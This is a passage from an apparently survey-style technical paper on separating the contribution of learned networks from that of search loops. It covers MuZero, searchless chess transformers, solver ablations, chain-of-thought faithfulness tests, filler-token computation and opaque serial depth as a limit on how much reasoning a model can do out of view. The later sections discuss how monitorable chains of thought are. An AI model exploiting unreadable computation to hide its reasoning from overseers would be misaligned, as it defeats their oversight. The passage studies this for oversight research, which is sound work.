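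Every variant that searched at test time had also trained with search, so the experiment can't show how much search would add to a network trained without it. Schrittwieser and colleagues removed search from both training and testing in Ms. Pacman. They kept the network size and amount of training the same and used Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from experience. The resulting player learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. Removing search from trained agents lowers their scores only slightly in this game, so most of the benefit of search must have reached the weights during training. But the learning method changed too, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of search.

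### How the gain changes with the size of the search

Switching search off gives only two points on the *iteration curve*. Schrittwieser and colleagues measured more. They trained their Go network with 800 simulations per move, which take about 0.1 seconds, and its playing strength kept rising as they allowed up to 10 seconds. Across this range, it also matched AlphaZero, which searches with the real rules rather than a learned model. The learned model was evidently accurate enough in Go to support searches a hundred times longer than those in training.

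By contrast, average scores over 57 Atari games rose only slightly up to about 100 simulations, levelled off and then declined a little. The network already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search" by the end of training.

In Ms. Pacman, a gap between the raw policy and the player using search lasted throughout training, because each update moved the policy towards the actions selected by search, but the improved policy also made the next search better. The gap in Go was much larger and also lasted throughout training.

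Hamrick and colleagues extended the search at test time to 625 simulations in their other seven tasks. Acrobot and Sokoban improved slightly and Minipacman got worse. The median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the normal budget, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulate along longer imagined paths. Searching with the real simulator instead of the learned model usually improved on the normal agent by only about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed hidden information there, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. Performance collapsed with a breadth-first search that ignored the policy prior, even in the real simulator. A longer search therefore helps only as far as the learned components remain accurate in the states it visits.

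Search should help more on unfamiliar inputs, because training has stored fewer useful answers for them. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and moving them to new ones. Search with the real simulator helped most when the agent had seen few mazes. Even then, scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the new kind of maze. Search could make up for some missing training, but it still relied on value estimates that had not generalized.

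Small searches can be enough to train a network. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero learned an effective Ms. Pacman policy with 6 simulations per move, fewer than the game's 8 possible actions, although larger searches led to much better scores. Hamrick and colleagues got reasonable results in Go and Sokoban with search trees only two moves deep. Much of what the network learns may therefore come from many shallow improvements rather than from copying long calculations.

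### Exchanging training for search

Another measure of the loop's work is how much extra training would make the search unnecessary. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this for Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a rhombic board, each trying to connect their own two sides. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and rated them relative to perfect play.

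On the 9×9 board, Jones varied the test-time search from 1 node to 512. At constant playing strength, ten times more training compute replaced about fifteen times the test-time compute, down to a search of a single node. Written as a formula, the test-time compute needed for a given rating is proportional to

(training compute)^−1.18,

since 10^1.18 is about 15. If the rate held over the whole range, reducing test-time compute by a factor of 512 would take about 200 times as much training compute. Jones also found that strength rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute. Taken together, the two results make a fifteenfold larger search worth roughly 500 Elo in the middle of the range. Near perfect play, extra search has little left to improve.

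The exchange rate compares multiples of training and search compute, but the absolute amounts are very different. The largest 9×9 training runs used about 10^17 operations. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reuses Jones's data, gives a figure of about 4 million operations per node for one of the smaller networks, so a 512-node search takes about 2 × 10^9. Training an agent 200 times longer to save one such search per move makes sense only if the agent will play a huge number of moves. Jones attributes the difference to the fact that a search has to optimize for only one position, while training has to optimize for the whole distribution of positions. The budget calculation by Hubinger and colleagues depends on the same distinction.

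All the agents used 64-node searches during training, so more training also meant more self-play with search. The trade-off is therefore largely between search during play and search during training. Playing strength doesn't show where the optimization happens, because a lightly trained network with a large search tree can have the same rating as a heavily trained one with no tree. It is unclear whether the rate of this trade-off holds in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar growth of strength with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but this doesn't cover the effect of search during play.

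### Grandmaster-level chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to play chess without tree search by predicting the results of a chess engine's search. The engine, Stockfish 16, spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion training examples and took the equivalent of about 24 years of computing on a single machine. The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 against humans in fast games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

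The same model's Lichess rating against other programs was only 2,299. The 596-point difference is a reminder that Elo figures from different pools of opponents are not comparable. Ruoss and colleagues therefore also ran their own tournament, which included AlphaZero and its open-source relative Leela Chess Zero:

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
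| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search adds 693 points to AlphaZero compared with playing from the policy alone, and 478 compared with playing from the value alone. For Leela, the gains are 566 and 440. The policy is closer to a true single pass, because a player that uses state values has to evaluate the position after each legal move (about 30 on average), which is already a search one move deep. The transformer also needs a separate pass for each legal move, but its input is the current position and the move rather than the resulting position.

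The transformer scored 2,299 in this tournament, which was 412 points below the version of Stockfish that had produced its training data. Ruoss and colleagues could not fully close this gap. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the transformer solved 95.4%, almost the same as AlphaZero with search (95.6%), although AlphaZero was 171 points stronger in full games. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so simple recall can't explain the result.

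A change in training can also erase an apparent benefit of search. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same chess setup to compare two ways of turning Stockfish's estimates into training targets. One assigned each estimate to a single bin, and the other spread it over neighbouring bins. With single bins, the 270-million-parameter transformer solved more puzzles than AlphaZero without search but fewer than AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Spreading the estimates closed the gap with the 400-simulation version, so the single-bin result did not show that those puzzles required search.

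Ruoss and colleagues say their model performs "no explicit search", but its layers could still look ahead internally, as researchers have reported for Leela Chess Zero's network.

Later work continues the searchless approach. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela line, aimed for playing strength rather than imitation of a search engine. Its 240-million-parameter network finds the only drawing move in a position where the defender can build a fortress. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trains a searchless model on labels from the newer Stockfish 17 to test it on positions unlike those in training. The strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, on another Elo scale.

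### Search written out by a language model

Language models can search using outside code or within their own output. DeepMind's *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) trains language models to play board games with both kinds of search. In external search, a hand-written tree search calls the model for moves and evaluations, much as AlphaGo Zero's search calls its network. In internal search, the model writes out a tree of possible continuations as text and then chooses a move.

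External and internal search both leave a record that people can read. In external search, the code determines which branch comes next and how the values combine, so an auditor can recompute the choice of move from the model's evaluations. In internal search, the model writes out the branches, the values and the final choice itself. An auditor can check whether the written tree supports the chosen move, but the text alone doesn't show that the model used the tree to choose it.

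## Testing language models with and without written reasoning

A language model that writes out its reasoning (a *chain of thought*) before answering is also running a loop. Each forward pass produces one token (a word or part of a word), which the program appends to the text for the next pass to read. Within a pass, each token's internal state can draw on earlier tokens only through the layer below, so a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token. With L layers, information therefore goes through at most L layers before the model has to write a token, while T written tokens allow T passes in sequence. Anyone with the weights could recompute the model's internal states from the text, so the text carries the whole state of the loop forward.

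An ordinary chain of thought is a loop with no stated objective that each step must improve. The model samples each token from a learned distribution. By contrast, the Sudoku solver can calculate E after every change, and an evolutionary search that uses a language model to propose programs scores each candidate. Because a chain of thought has no such score, experimenters measure how the written reasoning affects the final answer. They remove, shorten or alter the text, then have the model answer from what is left.

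### Answering at once

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks. The model answered each question both immediately and after writing out its reasoning, usually in three to six sentences. Reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on algebra problems with five options (AQuA), which is about two-thirds of the model's total improvement over guessing (20%). On easy science questions the model scored 96% either way, and its accuracy at choosing a plausible continuation of a text fell from 71% to 66% with reasoning.

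Newer models trained to write long chains of reasoning depend on them much more. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, let four open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters finish their chains, then replaced the chains with filler and forced an immediate answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On the 2024 AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the largest model's accuracy fell by 82 points.

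Without written reasoning, accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 13% to 33% and was highest for the largest model. Written reasoning added about the same number of points at every model size. With a baseline of zero, it accounts for about 80% of the full score for the model that scored 13% without it, and a little over 60% for the largest. The share is smaller for the largest model because that model scored higher in a single pass.

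These models learned to reason in text and were then tested without it, so the test resembles cutting steps from a finished network rather than training one without them. He and colleagues also made the second comparison, using small transformers on a task whose difficulty they could control. The network receives a sequence of n rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations and must give the final orientation. Guessing is right 1.7% of the time. Four-layer networks that learned to write the running result after every rotation were always right, up to n = 128. When He and colleagues replaced these written results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9% at every length.

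Networks trained to answer without a chain did much better on short sequences. In one pass, they could track about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. Four layers are therefore enough to track 8 rotations in one pass, but the network that had learned to use a chain could only guess without it.

He and colleagues prove an upper limit on any transformer's accuracy after such a replacement. Text that ignores the original chain, followed by one pass to produce the answer, amounts to a fixed number of passes, which is equivalent to a circuit of fixed depth. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed the task's *ceiling*, the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can achieve. For long sequences of these rotations, the ceiling is no better than guessing, given an unproven assumption in complexity theory that most specialists accept.

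A model can also do far less in one pass than its architecture allows. He and colleagues ran the same test on a version of the task equivalent to adding numbers on a 60-hour clock. The order of the steps doesn't matter there, and one pass can in principle handle any length, yet the chain-trained networks again fell to guessing without their chains. Similarly, when He and colleagues described the rotations in words, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 62% on four rotations with its chain and at most 3% without it, although a two-layer network can learn to track eight. Such a drop shows that a particular model needed written reasoning, but it takes a separate argument to show that the task requires it.

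Researchers also describe single-pass ability by task length. A model's *50% time horizon* is the time a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it must answer without written reasoning, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. The estimate is rough because Astra did so well on the longer tasks that the benchmark no longer measures its limit reliably. The paper still reports a significant increase since June 2026, when Gould, Ward and colleagues published such estimates for earlier models in *Think Fast*.

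The time a person needs for a task doesn't translate directly into a number of sequential steps for a model. A person adds a hundred numbers one after another, while a transformer can add many pairs at the same time. A half-hour horizon therefore shows that the model can complete, without written reasoning, tasks that take a person half an hour, but it gives little idea of how long a chain of dependent steps the model carried out internally.

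### Cutting the text short and adding mistakes

Lanham and colleagues also cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as with the full chain. This produces an iteration curve, except that it plots agreement with the final answer instead of correctness. They summarized each curve by the area above it, which is zero if cutting the chain never changes the answer.

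In a second test, a language model rewrote one sentence of the written reasoning to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. For example, one problem required taking 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20%, the original model calculated 6% and chose a wrong option. The same kind of area measures how often a mistake changed the answer.

| Benchmark | Gain in accuracy from reasoning (points) | Area when text is cut | Area when a mistake is added |
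|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science) | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

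How much written reasoning affects a model's answers is different from how much it improves them. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have introduced nearly as many errors as it fixed. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the model ignored its reasoning on this task.

Larger models also relied on the text less. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the larger model could confidently answer more of the questions without written reasoning. When they had a model reword parts of the chains, accuracy barely changed, so the exact wording probably did not carry hidden information in that model.

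Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. *LIFT* (2025) uses a graded version of the truncation test. For a question q, a chain with steps r_1 to r_n, and the answer a, the importance of step i and everything after it is

log p(a | q, r_1, …, r_n) − log p(a | q, r_1, …, r_(i−1)).

If the later steps raise the probability of an answer from 0.55 to 0.99, the model's top choice stays the same, so the original test shows no effect. This formula gives 0.59 (using natural logarithms). It measures support for a given answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so it cannot replace a stated objective that scores the quality of each step.

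The truncation curve has another weakness, which is that the remaining text may already contain the answer. He and colleagues checked for this on the 2024 AIME with their largest model:

| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy | Problems whose kept text already states the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

Accuracy rises closely with the chance of finding the answer in the text, so the curve mostly shows when the model wrote its answer down. Text after that point may check the answer or do nothing. The early part of the curve is more informative. Most answers were missing from the first half of the chain, which is evidence against the idea that the model settled on an answer in its first pass and then wrote reasoning that had no effect on it. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model could find an answer early and write it down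 later.

He and colleagues also shuffled the sentences in the finished chains, which changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model or benchmark. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy to the level of an empty chain, although the correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the scrambled texts. They conclude that the last pass only has to find the sentence with the answer, and that the sequential work happened while the model was writing. The sentence shuffling supports this well, but the token shuffling is weaker evidence because scrambled tokens are unlike anything the model saw in training and could confuse it.

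### Replacing the reasoning with dots

Deleting a chain removes the content of its steps and also the extra positions at which the network can compute. The *filler-token* control separates the two by putting meaningless tokens, usually dots, where the reasoning would be. If accuracy is A_0 with nothing, A_f with filler and A_c with the real chain, then

A_c − A_0 = (A_f − A_0) + (A_c − A_f).

The first bracket measures what the model gains from extra computation alone, and the second measures what the content adds. The experimenter fixes the dots in advance, so none depends on the result of an earlier pass and the network can process them all in parallel. Filler therefore adds parallel computation but doesn't let the model run more steps in sequence.

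Lanham and colleagues found no gain from filler on any of their eight benchmarks, but Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that transformers can learn to use it. They trained a 34-million-parameter model to decide whether any three items in a list of digit tuples add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. With twelve items, the model was always right when it had dots before the answer. Without the dots, it scored 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps.

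The task suits filler because the work divides into independent parts. Each dot's position can add one pair of items, the next layer can look for a third item that completes the sum, and the answer position can then check whether any dot found a match. On a second task, accuracy was 78.7% with neither filler nor a written chain, 93.6% with filler, and 95.1% with a written chain. Extra computation therefore accounts for 14.9 of the 16.4 points gained with the written chain, and the chain's content accounts for the other 1.5.

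The models learned to compute over filler dots only when the training data also contained written chains of independent steps. Training on filler alone left accuracy at about 71%, the same as with no filler. In eight of nine runs, chains whose later steps depended on earlier ones also failed to teach the skill. A gain from dots is therefore good evidence that extra computation helps, but the absence of a gain is hard to interpret, because a model that never learned to compute over dots may still use the positions of real words for calculations that the words don't describe.

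Recent large models benefit from filler without special training for it. According to Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, Ryan Greenblatt had found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts together from 18% to 34%. Brauer and colleagues extended the test to open-weight models:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler → filler | Kimi K2, no filler → filler |
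|---|---|---|
| Adding two facts (such as atomic numbers) | 21% → 24% | 27% → 35% |
| Finding a letter in the name of a city or element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solving a short system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet all helped by similar amounts when used as filler. Filler placed before the question did not help. Qwen 3 480B improved only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

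Brauer and colleagues also found that the networks' internal states at the dots carried intermediate results. In the addition task, they could decode the first fact from the early dots, the second from later ones and the sum just before the answer. When they copied the internal states at the dots from one question into another, the first question's answer rose sharply in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second.

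Deleting DeepSeek V3's dots lowers its accuracy on the equations by 30 points, even though the dots mean nothing. Similarly, if deleting a chain of ordinary sentences lowers accuracy, the model needed those steps, but the sentences may or may not describe what it computed during them. He and colleagues likewise note that their theorems hold whether or not the chain is faithful or readable.

On harder mathematics, filler seems to be a poor replacement for a chain of reasoning. He and colleagues tried four kinds of replacement text that ignored the original reasoning, including filler. All four gave accuracies within 11 points of each other and far below those with the real chain. This fits the theory, since filler can't add sequential steps, but these models may also never have learned to use filler well.

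### Opaque serial depth

A model's architecture limits how much sequential work it can do without writing anything readable. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define this limit precisely in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat the whole computation, including all passes, as one circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each, and mark the points where people can read the intermediate result, such as written tokens. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path that avoids all the marked points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables, which could replace any computation with a shallow circuit.

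Parallel work adds little to this depth. Adding 4,096 numbers takes 4,095 additions but a depth of only 12, because the circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds from circuits they can write down. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Their software produces somewhat looser bounds within seconds from the architecture alone, so developers can check a design before training it.

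For a transformer with L layers, internal vectors of size D and a text of T tokens, opaque serial depth grows in proportion to

L × (log T + log D).

A recurrent network instead passes a hidden vector from each token to the next, so an unreadable path can run along the whole text. Its depth grows in proportion to

(L + T) × log D.

With 60 layers, vectors of size 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, this gives 1,740 for the transformer and about 1.57 million for the recurrent network, ignoring constant factors. Recurrent-depth models such as Huginn instead repeat a block of layers, which multiplies the block's depth by the number of repetitions.

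All these figures depend on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over repeated steps. For example, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that the model has 28.6 times the depth of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't read its intermediate states, and 1.1 times if they can.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule. A written token counts as a readable point only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-understandable material, and if its developers have neither added invented tokens nor changed the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. They estimate the depth of a standard transformer as roughly

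L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. The 60-layer transformer above then has a depth of 4,920, however many tokens of reasoning it writes. Running its layers twice per token would double this to 9,840. If it passed hidden vectors forward for 1,000 steps instead of writing words, the depth would be 4.92 million.

The rule lets people calculate the depth before training, but it still counts a chain as readable if later training turns it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately accept this and recommend measuring readability separately. Depth also describes what the network could do, not what it does, so a low bound can rule out a long unwritten sequence of steps, but a high bound does not show that the network carries one out.

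Open-weight models that reason in text have stayed below 17,000 on this measure, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. The figures for closed models are secret, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think it possible that Astra's computation is two or three times as deep as that of OpenAI's models just before it. They note that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors', and that greater depth could be one cause, though the public evidence doesn't settle this.

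## Replacing the network with a random or simpler one

Stopping a loop early shows how good the network's answer is without further steps. The reverse experiment keeps the loop but replaces the network's output with random numbers, equal values for every option, or a simple rule. If the final answers don't get worse, training the network added nothing to their quality. That would be strong evidence that the optimization happens in the loop and the code around it, where people can read it.

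### The two-by-two design

Combining the two experiments gives four versions of a system, in which the network is trained or replaced and the loop is on or off. Write Q_11 for the quality of the full system, Q_10 for the trained network without the loop, Q_01 for the loop with a replacement network, and Q_00 for the replacement alone. The *interaction* is

I = Q_11 − Q_10 − Q_01 + Q_00.

The quantity I is the network's contribution with the loop on (Q_11 − Q_01) minus its contribution with the loop off (Q_10 − Q_00). If I is zero, the contributions of the network and the loop add up. A negative I usually means the two are partly redundant, and a positive I means each is more useful when the other is present.

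The *Shapley split*, which comes from game theory, divides the total gain between the parts. It adds the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each part contributes when it arrives. With two parts, the network's share is

½(Q_10 − Q_00) + ½(Q_11 − Q_01),

and the loop's share is the same expression with Q_10 and Q_01 exchanged. The shares always sum to Q_11 − Q_00. Each part gets what it adds on its own, plus half the interaction.

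Three invented examples show when this is informative:

| Example | Neither | Network only | Loop only | Both | Interaction | Network's share | Loop's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive system (accuracy, %) | 10 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Sudoku solver (puzzles solved, %) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Same Sudoku solver (correct blanks out of 50) | 6 | 48 | 15 | 50 | −7 | 38.5 | 5.5 |

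In the first system, the network adds 30 points whether or not the loop is on, so nobody could object to the split.

As in the earlier Sudoku example, the network swaps two digits and the loop repairs this by exchanging a pair of cells, but the loop gets stuck when it starts from a random grid. The two parts together solve every puzzle, while neither solves any alone. The 50–50 split comes entirely from the rule that divides the interaction equally between them, so it doesn't show which part did the work. No other percentage would be better, because removing either part leaves every puzzle unsolved. Scoring the same system by correct blanks instead of solved puzzles gives the network 88% of the gain. The four raw scores are therefore more useful than any split calculated from them.

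Many systems also lack one of the four versions. A network that only scores moves or connections produces no complete answer until some procedure uses the scores. Researchers then usually report Q_11 − Q_01, the network's contribution when the loop is on. This difference shows whether the finished system depends on its network.

### Random values in a tree search

The clearest case of a network that contributed nothing is a solver for the maximum independent set problem, which is to choose as many points of a graph as possible so that no two share an edge. In 2018, Li, Chen and Koltun published an influential solver that combines a graph neural network with a tree search. The program keeps a list of partial solutions and repeatedly takes one to extend. The network produces 32 alternative maps, each rating how likely every undecided point is to belong to the best set. For each map, the program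 adds the highest-rated point to the partial solution, excludes its neighbors, and repeats this down the ratings until it reaches a point it has already excluded. It then puts the longer partial solution back on the list.

The solver can also use two techniques from KaMIS, a conventional program for the same problem. *Reduction* shrinks the graph using rules that preserve the size of the best answer. For example, a point with only one neighbor can always go into the set. *Local search* improves a set by making small exchanges.

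Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022), in *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, rewrote the solver and replaced the network's ratings with random values. They also changed how the program manages its list of partial solutions. On 100 random graphs with 700 to 800 points, the average set sizes were:

| Configuration | Trained network | Random values |
|---|---|---|
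| Tree search alone | 37.13 | 33.69 |
| With reduction and local search | 43.90 | not reported |
| With reduction, local search and list changes | 43.91 | 44.02 |

The network adds 3.44 points to the plain tree search but subtracts 0.11 from the full solver. The interaction is −3.55, so the added techniques make the network's help redundant. The network's Shapley share is still 1.7 of the 10.2-point total gain, because it averages the network's effect on the full solver with its effect on the plain tree search, which nobody would choose to use. All four versions run the tree search, so these figures separate the network's contribution from that of the added techniques, but not from that of the loop as a whole.

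The result was the same on SATLIB, a set of 500 graphs built from logic problems. The network had trained on graphs of this family, so it should have had an advantage. The full solver averaged 426.37 with the network and 426.48 with random values. Without the added techniques, the trained solver completed a solution for only 2 of the 500 graphs within 30 seconds. Li and colleagues had reported an average of 426. Böther and colleagues could not reproduce this average in the default configuration, either with their own version of the code or with the original code and published or newly trained weights.

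Some of their other tests are less informative. On several families of graphs, reduction alone finds the best possible set almost instantly, so any network would look useless. Each configuration's average also covers only the graphs for which it found a solution. On one family, the plain tree search averaged 260 with random values, over 15 graphs, and 222 with the network, over 5 graphs, so the two averages aren't directly comparable.

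Replacing the network can also make solutions much worse, which shows that their quality depended on the network. Böther and colleagues tested Learning What to Defer, a solver in which a network trained by reinforcement learning decides which points to include, exclude or leave for later. On SATLIB, its solutions averaged 423.48 points, within 1% of the best known sizes. With random values in place of the network's output, the average fell to 144.85. On the random graphs with 700 to 800 points, it fell from 33.65 to 8.85.

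Böther and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning suits these problems better than learning from solved examples. But the comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because they ran Learning What to Defer without reduction or local search. The network in the tree search also helped a little when those techniques were left out. If Learning What to Defer had used them, random values might have done well there too. On the large random graphs, the trained version of Learning What to Defer did no better than the plain tree search with random values (33.65 against 33.69), although it was about forty times faster.

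Sets of the same size can have different members. The network could still determine which of several equally good answers the solver returns, as in the Sudoku with a thousand solutions. Testing this would require comparing the answers themselves.

### Distance rules for the travelling salesman

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Several solvers use a network to produce a *heatmap*, which rates every pair of cities by how likely the best tour is to connect them directly. A Monte Carlo tree search then takes a complete tour and repeatedly replaces a few of its connections with others, preferring those with high ratings. The usual measure of error is the gap, the percentage by which a tour is longer than the best one available for comparison.

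Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, replaced the network with a formula called SoftDist. If d_ij is the distance between cities i and j, the rating of their connection is

exp(−d_ij/τ) / (sum of exp(−d_ik/τ) over all other cities k),

which favors nearby cities. The single parameter τ sets how strongly it favors them. With the same search settings for every heatmap, SoftDist gave a gap of 1.44% on problems with 500 cities. Three of the four learned heatmaps did worse, with gaps from 1.64% to 3.41%. The exception was DIFUSCO, a diffusion model trained on solved problems of the same size, which reached 0.51%.

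A later test used search settings from another study and less than half the search time. With these better settings, a heatmap with the same tiny value everywhere gave a gap of 1.06%, compared with 0.90% to 1.26% for the learned heatmaps, so most of the ratings were no longer needed.

The settings therefore have to suit the replacement as well as the original network. *Beyond the Heatmap* (2024) reports experiments that tuned the search separately for each heatmap. On 1,000-city problems used for tuning, this reduced the gap for an empty heatmap from 5.49% to 1.06%. Someone who had tested the empty heatmap only with the default settings would have greatly overestimated how much a network adds. The gaps on the test problems, after tuning, were:

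| Heatmap | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.66% | 1.16% | 3.79% |
| Neighbor ranks | 0.50% | 0.85% | 2.13% |
| SoftDist | 0.43% | 0.80% | 2.94% |
| Att-GCN (learned) | 0.69% | 1.09% | 3.02% |
| UTSP (learned) | 0.90% | 1.53% | not tested |
| DIFUSCO (learned) | 0.33% | 0.53% | 2.36% |

Good tours connect a city to one of its five nearest neighbors more than 94% of the time. The neighbor-rank heatmap uses this by rating each connection by how often optimal tours use a neighbor of that rank. This simple table of frequencies beats every learned heatmap on 10,000 cities. It also transfers better. When heatmap methods fitted to 500 cities were applied to 10,000, DIFUSCO's gap rose from 2.36% to 5.27%, while the neighbor-rank gap stayed at 2.13%.

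DIFUSCO is still the best on the two smaller sizes, so its network contributes something there. It also takes longer. On 1,000 cities, generating the heatmaps for the test set takes about 12 minutes, and the search takes a little over 3. A fairer comparison would give the simple heatmaps those 12 minutes as extra search time.

All the replacements use prior knowledge. Even with an empty heatmap, the search uses distances to decide which connections to consider. Someone chose τ by running the whole solver on sample problems, and the neighbor ranks come from optimal tours. Tuning the search can take about as much effort as training a network, according to *Beyond the Heatmap*. So these solvers also depend on optimization done in advance, but its results are in a few settings or a short table that people can read.

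The same study uses SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to attribute differences in tour length to individual search settings. The number of candidate connections per city had a strong effect, and the number of simulations per move had very little. Because the analysis covers only search settings, it doesn't measure how much the search contributes relative to the network.

Poor training objectives may explain part of the result. Xia and colleagues point out that the networks are trained on a substitute objective that doesn't involve the search. They chose τ, however, based on the tours that the search produced. AlphaGo Zero's network, unlike these, learned from its own search. A network trained to help this tree search might beat the distance rules by more than DIFUSCO does. It would still have to compete with LKH-3, a conventional solver whose gap on 500 cities, in the same time, was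 about one-fortieth of the gap that the search achieved with DIFUSCO.

### MuZero with a uniform prior

In a system with several learned components, replacing one can change how well another works. MuZero's search uses a learned model of the environment, a policy prior and a value estimate. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) varied the first two. The search used either the learned prior or a uniform one, which rates all actions equally, and either the learned model or the real environment's rules. Every version used random playouts in place of the value network's estimates, so that those estimates could not hide errors in the model.

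They trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. With a uniform prior and the learned model, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than with the real rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the learned prior, search with enough simulations beat the prior acting alone in the two control tasks, but not in Breakout at any number of simulations they tried.

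With the real rules, the difference between the two priors shrank as the number of simulations grew, as expected if the prior only saves time by pointing to good actions. With the learned model, the difference stayed large in the two control tasks even with more simulations, which suggests that the prior does more there than save time.

The prior also keeps the search away from actions whose results the model predicts poorly. MuZero's model learns from the actions the agent takes, so it gets little training on others. He, Moerland and colleagues compared all short action sequences and found that the model's errors were larger for those the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole, they also found that the errors along the paths the search explored were smaller with the learned prior than with the uniform one.

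In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the prior's contribution therefore depends strongly on how inaccurate the learned model is. A single figure for "the network" would combine the effects of the prior and the model. The result also limits what a readable search can guarantee. This search follows the same hand-written rules with either prior, but without the learned prior, those rules lead it to actions that the model wrongly rates highly, which is a form of exploiting a learned score.

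### Language models that evolve programs

Replacing a language model that writes code with random values isn't useful, since random characters almost never form a working program. Researchers have instead used a weaker model, or kept the model and simplified the loop, in studies of *evolutionary program search*. In this method, a language model proposes programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the best ones go into later prompts as examples to improve on. The best-known such system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. As *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains, the search runs entirely at inference time, without training the model on the problem. Any information gained about the problem during the search is therefore in the stored programs and prompts, which people can read.

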